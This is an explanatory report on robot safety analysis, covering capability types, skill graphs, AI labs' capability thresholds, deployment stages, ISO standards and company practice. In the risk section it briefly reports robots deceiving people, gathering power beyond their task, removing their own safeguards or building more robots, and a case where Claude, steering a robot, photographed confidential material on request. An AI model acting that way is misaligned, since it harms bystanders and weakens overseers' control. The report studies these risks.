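A capability is relevant to safety if gaining, losing or changing it would alter the likelihood or severity of some harm. Hazard-creating capabilities, such as lifting heavy objects, opening containers and walking up to people, make a harm possible. Protective capabilities, such as detecting a person, stopping, and feeling a cup begin to slip, prevent harm. A robot may have a hazard-creating capability without the protective one that should go with it. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that can serve milk but has no sense of smell, so it cannot tell when the milk has gone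 off.

Hazard-creating and protective capabilities call for different evidence. Suppose the example robot opens a child-resistant medicine bottle in only 5% of attempts. Its reasoning model can try again after a failure, and over 20 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A hazard-creating capability can therefore matter even if it rarely works. Now suppose the robot detects a person in its path 95% of the time. Over 20 encounters, the chance that it misses someone at least once is also about 64%, so a protective capability can be inadequate even if it rarely fails. The success rates are invented, and the calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is only roughly true because a stiff cap makes every attempt on that bottle harder.

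Many capabilities belong to both kinds. Fine dexterity lets a robot open a bottle of tablets and also take a child's hand without hurting it. The label therefore has to describe the capability's role in a particular loss scenario. Sometimes the maker can separate the roles. A limit on twisting force might keep the bottle shut without affecting the robot's gentlest movements. But undoing a child's coat and undoing the catch on a stair gate may take similar forces, in which case the robot has to recognise which it is doing.

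A robot's memory of a home can also both improve safety and create risks. Sinha and colleagues want robots to remember that someone has loosened a lid, because some ways of gripping the jar are then unsafe. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes the same robot as a mobile camera and microphone that has memorised the household's floor plan and schedule, which would be valuable to a burglar. A leaked schedule is not in itself a harm as ISO defines it, so an analyst who follows the standard strictly could miss it. A maker could reduce the conflict by having the robot keep different facts for different lengths of time. The robot needs to remember a loose lid until someone tightens it, and a peanut allergy for years, but it has little need for a record of when the house was empty last March. Old memories can also mislead the robot, for example when a resident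 who could hold a full cup in spring has developed a tremor by autumn.

Some capabilities are dangerous only in combination. Fetching a bottle, unscrewing its cap and pouring out the contents are harmless with water, but a robot that does all three with bleach and then with ammonia produces a toxic gas. Testing each capability separately would not reveal this danger, and testing every combination is impractical. Forty basic capabilities form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, even without counting the different objects involved.

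Similar problems can arise between the robot's own layers. Sinha and colleagues warn that a planner and a controller with mismatched timing can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, the reasoning model might choose a clear spot on the table for the tea, and the arm might lower the cup there a second later, after a child has put a hand on it. Berman and colleagues observed a milder form of interference, in which a vision-language-action model did worse when language models supervised it than it did on its own. It lost most of its performance with older supervisors but much less with the best recent ones, which also helped with tasks it could not do alone. An analyst therefore has to assess the assembled robot as well as its parts.

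### Working back from a harm

One way to find the relevant capabilities is to start with a loss scenario and list what the robot must be able to do for it to happen, and what could interrupt it. For three dangers from the earlier analyses, the result might be:

| Loss scenario | Hazard-creating capabilities | Protective capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lets go of the tea too early | Gripping a full cup, walking with it, holding it over a lap | Measuring how much of the weight the person has taken, keeping the fingers closed until then |
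| The robot leaves a blanket on a hot heater | Carrying cloth, reaching the heater | Recognising the heater, knowing that the cloth could catch fire |
| A dog trips the robot, which falls on someone | Walking among people and animals | Noticing low, fast-moving things, recovering balance |

Gripping, carrying and walking make up most of the middle column. The maker can limit these capabilities but can't remove them, because the robot needs them to do its job. Most of the useful work is in the right-hand column.

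Engineers of automated vehicles have a more exact tool for this step, the skill graph. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a diagram in which each box is a skill, each arrow means "depends on", and the arrows never form a loop. Skills fall into seven categories, from the system as a whole, through behaviour, planning, perception and action, down to collecting sensor data and driving the motors. For example, to stay in its lane, a car must plan a path between the lane's edges. To do that, it must perceive the course of the lane, estimate its own position and motion, and control its sideways movement, which usually depends on the steering.

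A small graph for handing over the tea might look like this:

- Hand over a cup
  - Find the person's hand
    - Collect camera images
  - Plan a path that keeps the cup upright
    - Estimate the cup's position and tilt
      - Collect camera images
      - Measure forces on the fingers
  - Judge when the person has taken the weight
    - Measure forces on the fingers
  - Open the fingers
    - Drive the finger motors

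Force measurement appears twice in this list but would be a single box in the diagram, with two arrows leading to it. If the finger sensors drift, the robot may misjudge both how far the cup is tilted and when to let go. An analyst could easily overlook this shared weakness in a plain list of capabilities.

Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, show how a hazard becomes a requirement on one box. Their vehicle drives unmanned along the hard shoulder of a motorway, at up to 10 kilometres per hour, to shield road workers from traffic. The hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. One of the worst scenarios was that the vehicle steers fully left into moving traffic. The team proposed two safeguards:

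1. A limit of 3 degrees on steering to the left. The vehicle would then drift into traffic slowly enough for other drivers to react, which lowers the hazard from the strictest of the car industry's four safety classes, D, to class B.
2. A safe distance from the lane marking at all times, which the team sets at a minimum of 0.28 metres. For the skill of controlling sideways movement, this becomes a maximum overshoot of 0.28 metres.

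The links matter because the safety goal also puts a requirement on the planning skill. If the vehicle can overshoot by 0.28 metres and must still stay 0.28 metres from the marking, its planned path has to run at least 0.56 metres from the marking.

Nolte and colleagues use "skill" for an activity the system must carry out, and "ability" for how well it can do so at a given moment. An ability graph is a skill graph with current performance levels added, so that the vehicle can monitor itself. In the tea task, a dark room would lower the level for camera images, then for finding the hand, and then for the whole handover. The robot could respond by putting the cup on a table instead. *How to Drive* (2024) notes that researchers use the two terms inconsistently, and Nolte and colleagues corrected a translation error in earlier work that had swapped them.

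Skill graphs also make it easier to track changes in what a robot must be able to do. Jatzkowski and colleagues ask experts to draw a basic graph for each behaviour once. Software then looks up each element of the operating domain in a store of expert knowledge and adds the skills it requires. In a home, a glass door or a toddler would each add skills to the graph. According to *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), how well a skill must be performed also depends on the scenario. For example, judging when someone has taken the weight of a cup is harder if their hands shake.

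The method has serious limits for a general-purpose robot. Jatzkowski and colleagues report that experts drawing graphs by hand can forget crucial skills, and an automated tool can likewise miss skills that are absent from its knowledge base. According to *How to Drive*, nobody had a graph of all the abilities needed for driving safely on public roads in 2024, and driving is only one task. Brettin and colleagues argue that a single neural network trained from sensor input to movement must contain the same capabilities implicitly. That is probably also true of a vision-language-action model, but its maker can't inspect a capability such as judging when the person has taken the weight, and has to test it through the robot's behavior.

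A skill graph also covers only what the robot needs for its task. The graph for handing over tea, for example, doesn't include unlocking the front door. A skill graph is therefore much better for finding protective capabilities than unexpected ones that create hazards.

### Setting thresholds in advance

AI laboratories often start by defining the level at which a capability would be dangerous. They then test new models against that level and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, finds such thresholds in most developers' policies.

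OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which capabilities the company tracks most closely. The risk must be:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
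4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new way for severe harm to occur, and needs safeguards even during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

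OpenAI's framework has no category for robots, either among the areas it tracks or among the further areas the company is researching. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses the same three areas. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no robot category either, although Google DeepMind makes some of the best-known robot models. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

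Robots can still come under these frameworks through the harm they might help to cause. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds applies to a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can make a dangerous biological agent without human intervention. That equipment could include a pair of robot arms at a laboratory bench. At Anthropic, Berman and colleagues argue that even modest gains in handling objects matter for safety, because operating a fixed arm for ordinary work in a laboratory or light factory is already a plausible job for a language model. Their study is research and does not commit the company to a threshold.

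The tea task would not meet OpenAI's criteria. A scald is plausible, measurable and immediate, but it injures only one person. Large sales could raise the total. At the earlier rough estimate of 0.6 scalds a year per household, 100,000 households would have 60,000 scalds a year, including 3,000 grave injuries if one scald in 20 were grave. The harm still would not be net new, because people already scald each other with tea. OpenAI deliberately reserves the framework for extreme harms and handles lesser ones by other means, so this exclusion is not a flaw. But a robot maker that used the same criteria unchanged would ignore nearly every injury its product is likely to cause.

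### What each approach misses, and how they combine

Starting from hazards keeps the analysis tied to how people could get hurt. It identifies protective capabilities as well as dangerous ones, and it produces requirements that engineers can test. But analysts tend to leave out scenarios that require abilities they believe the robot lacks. If they think its fingers are too clumsy to open a child-resistant cap, they have little reason to consider the medicine cabinet. If a software update later lets the robot open the cap, nothing in the original analysis will show them that it needs revising.

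Thresholds are better for catching this kind of change, because the maker can test for bottle-opening after every update without having imagined a particular household. A company that sets its thresholds early also commits itself before it has a finished product to sell, when it is less tempted to explain away a bad result.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities treat more capability as worse, but too little of a protective capability is also dangerous. They also take little account of where the robot is, and lifting 10 kilograms overhead is much less dangerous inside a fence than above a cot. Finally, a model that tests below a threshold may not stay below it for long. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts by AI models to spread out a T-shirt with a two-armed robot, all of them failures, before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra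 succeeded in November 2026.

Google's framework already combines the two approaches. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, and defines each of its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to follow such a path. A robot maker could do the same for less extreme harms. For the medicine bottle, the steps might be:

1. Describe the loss scenario. A child asks for sweets, and the robot opens a bottle of tablets and hands it over.
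2. List the minimal set of capabilities. The robot must find the bottle, reach it, open it and pass it on. Suppose it can already do everything except open it.
3. Set the threshold on the missing capability. Because a rare success is enough, the threshold could be a single opened bottle in a long series of attempts. An ordinary screw cap could serve as an early warning, much like the "alert thresholds" that Google sets below its critical levels.
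4. Set a minimum for the matching protective capability. Before the robot enters a home with children, it must recognise medicine and refuse to hand it to a child in nearly every trial.
5. Repeat the tests after each change to the software, and send any surprising new capability back to the hazard analysts.

The last step is needed because a robot can do things that no scenario includes. If someone sees it pick a lock during a tidying test, the analysts have to start from that capability and work out who could be hurt. The maker still has to rank the combined list for each deployment stage.

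### When the capability comes from outside

A robot maker does not control all of its robot's capabilities. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a test of general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks resembled household and light industrial work. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. On the same simulated robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

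Performance varied widely between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, which accounts for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every episode of the navigation task. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. This combination is awkward for safety because such a robot can reliably carry a plate to any room in the house but may not be able to put it down in the right place.

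A model can also pass the test without being safe. When it pours water through a coffee dripper, it can spill up to 5% and still pass. With 200 millilitres of hot water, up to 10 millilitres could land on the counter or on someone's hand.

OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in September for its skill at using computers, not for controlling robots, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a creditable picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In XDOF's tests of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, 量子位 reports. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second for robot control, ahead of any system designed for it. Playground sells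 robot evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but its ranking is consistent with the other results.

As recently as July, Berman and colleagues had concluded that leading language models could not control humanoids without a separately trained movement policy. Their tasks and interfaces differed from those of Artificial Analysis, so the two sets of scores can't be compared to measure a rate of improvement. They do show that claims about what language models can't do with robots should include a date.

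The maker of the example robot could change its list of hazard-creating capabilities by installing a newer reasoning model, without changing the hardware. An owner who can send commands to the robot from other software could do the same without the maker's knowledge. The maker should therefore consider what the best available model could do with this body, as well as what its own model does. Google similarly tries to test its language models with the extra tools and computing power that others are likely to add. A newer model may also bring better protective capabilities, such as recognising that a bottle contains medicine, but these need their own tests.

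### Severe misuse or ordinary accidents

The same capability can lead to harm in quite different ways. Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups:

- Contextual hazards, where safety depends on the situation as it unfolds. They range from purely physical dangers, such as collisions and falls, to semantic ones such as the blanket on the heater.
- Misalignment, where the robot acts against people's values although its user meant no harm. The plan may be wrong, or the plan may be fine and the action wrong, as when a robot asked to pick up a bag of crisps crushes them. The group also includes offensive gestures, deceiving people, and gathering resources or power that the task does not require.
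- Adversarial actors, who misuse the robot's normal capabilities or attack its software. An attacker might edit a warning sign out of the camera image, for example.

Opening medicine bottles could cause harm in all three ways. The robot might bring the right tablets to someone who has already taken them that morning. If told to make sure a resident takes their medicine, it might crush the tablets into their soup without asking. Or a visitor might tell it to fetch the strongest painkillers in the house. The capabilities that protect against these harms are, respectively, remembering the last dose, respecting a refusal, and knowing whose orders to follow. The groups overlap, since a crushed bag of crisps could also count as a physical failure, but using all three stops an analyst from covering accidents and forgetting malice.

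People disagree about which of these deserves attention first. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, argues for working on severe harms now, including deliberate misuse. At present, a misused AI system usually has to persuade a human to do the physical work, but a capable robot could collect the parts of a weapon, assemble it and put it in a crowded place by itself. Robots also tend to run their models on board to avoid delays and lost connections, which makes it easier for a user to remove the safeguards. Safeguards trained for conversation may not carry over to controlling a robot. The institute cites an experiment in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material for a user on request, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

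The institute acknowledges that ordinary failures are common. It estimates that robots typically succeed 80 to 90% of the time in controlled tests, and expects them to do worse in real use. But it argues that makers will have to fix these failures to sell their robots, so independent researchers should concentrate on robots that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory called Convergent Robotics, also think that most risks of advanced robots go beyond immediate injury. These risks include robots removing their own physical safeguards or building more robots.

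The market argument is weaker for rare accidents than for frequent ones. If a maker reduced serious scalds to one per 100,000 hot drinks, a household that ordered ten drinks a day would expect one serious scald about every 27 years, so hardly any buyer would notice a problem. But 100,000 such households would suffer 3,650 serious scalds a year. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that past technologies severely harmed large numbers of workers before regulation caught up. Accidents also require no further progress in AI, since a 60-kilogram robot can already fall on someone. By contrast, the institute concedes that attackers would still find humans easier to use than robots, because robots have poor dexterity.

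That concession is becoming weaker. In mid-2026 the institute wrote that developers do not let language models control robots directly because the models perform poorly, but results from that autumn have made this out of date. Catastrophic misuse would still require far more than the ability to fit parts on a conveyor, though there may be less time to prepare for it than the institute assumed.

The maker of the example robot should spend most of its testing before the first sale on ordinary accidents, because they are likely and easy for the market to miss. Some protective capabilities, such as a dependable stop, also help against misuse. However, an accident rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who looks for the one request in 100,000 that works and then repeats it. The maker also needs to make some decisions about misuse before the first sale, including whether owners can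 replace the robot's models and who can send it commands. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring robots after release may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

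## Deployment stages and what changes between them

A maker can release the same robot in steps, starting behind a fence and ending in people's homes. Each step is a deployment stage, and five variables define it:

- Tasks: what people may ask the robot to do.
- Place: the floors, furniture, lighting and other machines around it.
- People present: who can come within its reach, and whether they could get out of its way.
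- Autonomy: how much the robot decides for itself.
- Supervision: who is watching, and how quickly they could step in.

Changing any of the deployment conditions, such as who is present, starts a new stage and may bring new legal duties, even if the robot stays the same. For example, if a warehouse begins to admit school groups, its old hazard analysis no longer fits because different people are now present.

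A robot's autonomy is distinct from how closely people supervise it. A robot may plan a whole task by itself both in a test cell, where an engineer watches with a hand on the stop button, and in a home with nobody in the room. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from a system's capabilities and operating environment, so a maker can give a very capable robot little autonomy at first. There is no agreed scale for autonomy. ISO's vocabulary for robotics contains little guidance on assessing it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *nobody knows what a robot is*. A maker therefore has to specify which decisions the robot may make. For instance, the robot might choose its own route but have to ask before it opens a cupboard.

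A robot's operating domain, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which its designers expect it to work safely. For the example robot, these might be level, dry floors, indoor lighting and loads of up to 10 kilograms. A deployment stage is a decision about where the robot goes, so somebody has to check that the conditions there fall within the domain. A warehouse manager can inspect the floor and keep it level and dry, but a bathroom floor at home gets wet when someone showers.

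Engineers of automated cars can describe an operating domain mostly by roads, weather and traffic, because the task is always driving. For a general-purpose robot, the description of a deployment stage also has to include the robot's tasks. For example, putting a blanket on a heater is dangerous even where the floor is level, dry and well lit.

### Four stages for the example robot

The stages below are hypothetical, and a real maker would probably use more of them.

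| | Fenced test cell | Staffed warehouse | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Trials that engineers choose | Carrying boxes of known goods | Bringing meals and drinks, tidying rooms | Whatever anyone asks |
| Place | Level floor with nothing in the way | Level floor, marked lanes, forklifts | Corridors and bedrooms that staff keep clear | Stairs, rugs, clutter, a hot stove |
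| People present | Nobody while the robot moves | Trained adult workers | Frail residents, staff, visitors | Anyone, including toddlers and guests |
| Autonomy | Engineers start each trial | Plans its route within a set job | Plans tasks from a list and asks about others | Plans any task it accepts |
| Supervision | An engineer at the stop button | A supervisor on the floor | Carers nearby, busy with other work | Often nobody |

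In the test cell, nearly all the protection comes from the surroundings. A fence keeps people out, a switch stops the robot if someone opens the gate, and an overhead line catches the robot when it stumbles. Everyone outside would be safe even if the robot couldn't detect people at all. But engineers can't learn there how well it detects people, because even in 1,000 hours in an empty cell it never has to detect anyone.

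Scheduling a robot to run when workers are away can partly substitute for a fence. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March 2025 a Figure robot operated there only during off-hours, when it practised picking up and placing parts. This is a sensible stage between the test cell and the staffed workplace, because the robot is tested on the real floor with real parts before it works around people. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had boasted in February of a "fleet" already at work, but this was not evidence of safety around people, because by BMW's account the robot was still running only during off-hours.

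In the staffed warehouse, a fence no longer separates the robot from people, but the public is still kept out. The workers are healthy adults who know how the robot usually behaves, wear safety shoes and keep to marked lanes, and managers control what the robot carries. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation by Prather, a director of the standards organisation ASTM International, names mechanical stability and safe lifting as the main concerns in warehouses. In elder care, the concerns shift to physical contact, emotional trust and ethics.

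In a care home, the robot no longer works only around trained, healthy adults. Some residents will not remember what the robot is, and some cannot move out of its way. A resident who feels unsteady may grab the robot's arm for support. But a care home still has staff on duty day and night, records of allergies and medicines, and a manager who can take the robot out of service. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe a resident who tells the robot, "Give me my insulin." They want the robot to recognise that it does not have the authority to do this, decline without upsetting the resident, alert the nursing staff and record what happened.

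The robot's refusal works because a nurse is there, but in a private home the same refusal could leave someone without insulin. The home also has no medicine chart, manager or induction course, so the user's only training is what they read in the handbook. Nearly all the protection has to come from the robot, the owner's common sense and any remote help from the maker.

Supervision alone can change how much danger a robot poses. As an invented example, suppose the robot does 100 tasks a day and one task in 1,000 includes an unsafe step, which makes 36.5 unsafe steps a year. If a warehouse supervisor interrupts four out of five, about seven will be completed. In a home where nobody is watching, all 36.5 will be completed, five times as many, although the robot makes mistakes at the same rate. If the warehouse logs only accidents, the maker will underestimate the danger at home, so the log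 has to include every intervention.

The later stages are safer in some respects. A home has no forklifts and no loading dock to fall from, and a robot in a one-person flat passes far fewer people in a day than one in a warehouse with 200 staff. An analyst who only adds hazards at each stage will keep some that no longer apply.

### Which standard covers which setting

ISO divides its robot safety standards mainly by where robots work. Its robotics committee has separate working groups for industrial robots, service robots, self-balancing industrial robots, other industrial mobile robots, and requirements that industrial and service robots share. Different standards therefore apply to the example robot as it moves from stage to stage.

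The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions of the standard's first part, which covers the robot itself. The old edition listed six areas that designers had to consider in a risk assessment, including maintenance and unexpected start-up. The new edition replaces these with a single requirement to carry out a risk assessment in accordance with ISO 12100. It also mentions the annex of significant hazards only in an informative note, whereas the annex used to be a direct input to the assessment.

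Anyone who claims to follow ISO 10218 must use ISO 12100's cycle. ISO 10218 now gives designers less guidance on which hazards to look for and more rules about what to build. Its design chapter has roughly tripled in length and now covers cybersecurity, and the maintenance rules have moved into the chapters on design and instructions.

The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues interpret this change to mean that safety depends on the whole application, not just the robot. For example, an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can injure someone when holding a knife. This idea suits a general-purpose robot well, though it may change its application several times an hour.

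However, the standard applies only to industrial settings such as factories and warehouses. It excludes medical robots, service robots that interact with the public, and consumer products for the home. It was also not written for walking robots. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

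ISO is writing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, it was still a committee draft and needed at least two more rounds of approval. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. If the example robot carried a box from a stockroom to the shop counter, it would leave the standard's scope when it entered the public area.

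The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that someone steers remotely down the same aisle. It does not cover dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal. A second part, on fitting these robots into a particular workplace, is still to come. A different draft would apply if the example robot stood on a wheeled base that stayed upright without power, because ISO is writing separate rules for industrial mobile robots that do not balance actively.

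Care homes and private homes come under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in both personal and commercial use. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, says the final text was registered on 24 July 2025, but ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The revision considers the conditions in which people and robots touch each other. It is not intended for industrial or medical uses, and the medical exclusion may be difficult to apply in a care home. Bringing a resident tea is plainly a service, but supporting them through physiotherapy might count as medical.

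ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at an earlier stage. It is a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, including service robots for people of "any age or ability". Its second version dates from April 2026, according to ISS. The draft excludes robots covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, so it would mainly help with robots that neither standard covers. If it conflicted with either standard, that standard would take precedence because it applies to a more specific kind of machine.

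| Stage | Most relevant standard | Status | Left open for the example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced test cell | ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Walking and balance |
| Staffed warehouse | ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Walking and balance, until ISO 25785-1 is ready |
| Care home | ISO 13482:2014 | Published, revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Medical tasks |
| Private home | ISO 13482:2014 | Published, revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Tasks that nobody listed |

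Prather concludes that no current standard fully addresses balance, so it is a problem in every row. Eide and Holt point out that these standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but do not test whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise that it should decline one. A robot could therefore meet the standard for its setting and still put the blanket on the heater.

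### How companies release their robots

Companies follow the order of the four stages only loosely. According to Eide and Holt, Agility Robotics reports that its Digit robot is in commercial use in logistics. Apptronik's Apollo 2 has worked in Mercedes-Benz plants. Diligent Robotics reports that its Moxi robot has made more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries in hospitals. 1X Technologies is already shipping its two-legged robot, NEO, for use in private homes.

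One reason to deploy robots in homes early is that homes provide valuable data. Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home*, written for investors, argues that exposure to stairs, clutter, fragile dishes, pets and spoken requests makes the underlying model more general, which raises the value of every robot in use. The same conditions make a home hard to analyse. A company that waits until its robot is safe there gives up data that might have made it safer, so supervised trials are the obvious compromise.

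Figure has taken roughly that course. Its current robot, Figure 03, has soft coverings and a safer battery, which Figure presents as changes for home use. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure said in September that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials (about 56%) in 30 homes where they had not trained. Nobody outside the company has tested the robots' performance in homes. The success rate is also a poor measure of safety, because the other 183 trials could have ended with a robot standing still or with a broken glass. An analyst would want to know how many ended each way.

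Adcock hopes that a Figure robot will manage several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027. Figure would offer robots to consumers only after proving that they are safe and reliable, and customers would probably lease them. Leasing could improve safety, because a company that still owns a robot can more easily recall it or limit its tasks. Figure has not stated publicly how safe the robots must be before it offers them to consumers, so outsiders cannot check whether it has kept its promise.

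A company that supplies only a model has less control over the deployment stage. Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics ER 2 reasoning model to developers through an online interface and requires no particular hardware, so the same model could plan for a robot behind a fence or one in a kitchen. The company manages this difference through its terms of use, in which it tells developers to use discretion before putting the model into production, commercial or public settings, and bans safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A care home might count as healthcare, and if so, the example robot could not use this model at its third stage. Such terms are a much weaker safeguard than a fence because they work only if developers read and follow them.

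OpenAI's plans are known mainly from an undated job advertisement, *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, for someone to develop hazard analyses, risk assessments and safety cases for its robots. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The duties include FMEA and HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment, a method used in the car industry), and working with engineers from the earliest stages of development. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI intends to use structured hazard analysis, but not that it has done any. The standards listed include ISO 10218 and ISO 12100 but not ISO 13482, which may mean OpenAI expects to start in industry, though the list only gives examples.

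Makers of humanoids publish very little hazard analysis. Negri's analysis of Amazon's warehouse robots is a rare example from a company, and those robots have a much narrower job than humanoids. Companies understandably keep these documents private, since competitors and injured people's lawyers could use a list of the ways a product might hurt someone. But outsiders then have to judge a robot by videos and success rates, and they cannot tell whether its maker has considered a hazard, such as a visiting toddler, or just hasn't encountered it yet.

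### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his central claim, that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also says the company had disregarded several of his proposals in its rush to bring a humanoid to market.

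The allegations bear on more than one stage. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post that describes the complaint in detail, Gruendel alleges that:

- When he joined in 2024, Figure lacked safety procedures, a system for reporting incidents and a process for assessing risks.
- Employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.
- A malfunctioning robot struck a steel refrigerator, left a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missed an employee.
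- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- Figure turned towards homes although its robots could not reliably sense when someone was near.
- The company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

Figure denies this. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier, and that Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, in early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial.

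Some of the public record counts against each side. Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety in January 2025, with Gruendel in charge, and heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* described it as still being set up. The announcement suggests that Figure had some interest in safety, though announcing a centre takes little effort. In June 2025, Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn. However, the post was about the battery, and an employee's public post is weak evidence of what they thought about the danger of being hit by the robot.

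Even if the force figure is correct, an impact test measures only the hazard. The risk also depends on how often the robot would move that fast near someone's head and on what would stop it. A robot this strong could be acceptable behind a fence. The most important allegation for a move into homes is therefore that the robot lacks presence sensing, because a home would have no fence to make up for it.

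### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA) is a formal scheme for deciding when a robot may move to the next stage. Eide and Holt of Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States, proposed it in a September 2026 paper. Each permission covers one robot doing one class of task at one site. The example robot could hold several permissions at once, such as one for carrying boxes in a warehouse and a more limited one for serving meals in a care home.

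Each grant has five parts:

| Part | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 (remote control) to A5 (fully open autonomy) | No robot can currently qualify for A5 |
| Contact | C0 (none), C1 (near people), C2 (physical help), C3 (clinical) | At most A2 for C2, with live supervision, and A1 for C3 |
| Environment | E0 (industrial), E1 (certified institution), E2 (private household) | Evidence from a lower class does not count in a higher one |
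| Learning | LM0 (frozen), LM1 (controlled updates), LM2 (learns on site), LM3 (learns from other robots) | At most A4, A4, A3 and normally A2, respectively |
| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended or revoked | A robot earns its status by logged work under supervision |

Serving tea in a care home would probably be C1 work. The example robot might start at A2, which means that someone supervises each task, and aim for A3, where it works by itself within set conditions. To earn A3 in an institution, a robot would need:

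- at least 400 supervised hours of this class of task at this site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of something the robot did;
- the correct fallback behaviour in at least 98% of cases;
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse.

At eight hours a day, 400 hours takes 50 days. The permitted rate allows one intervention in that time, so meeting it is weak statistical evidence about rare injuries. If a supervisor intervenes twice, the robot has to continue until it reaches 800 hours without a third intervention.

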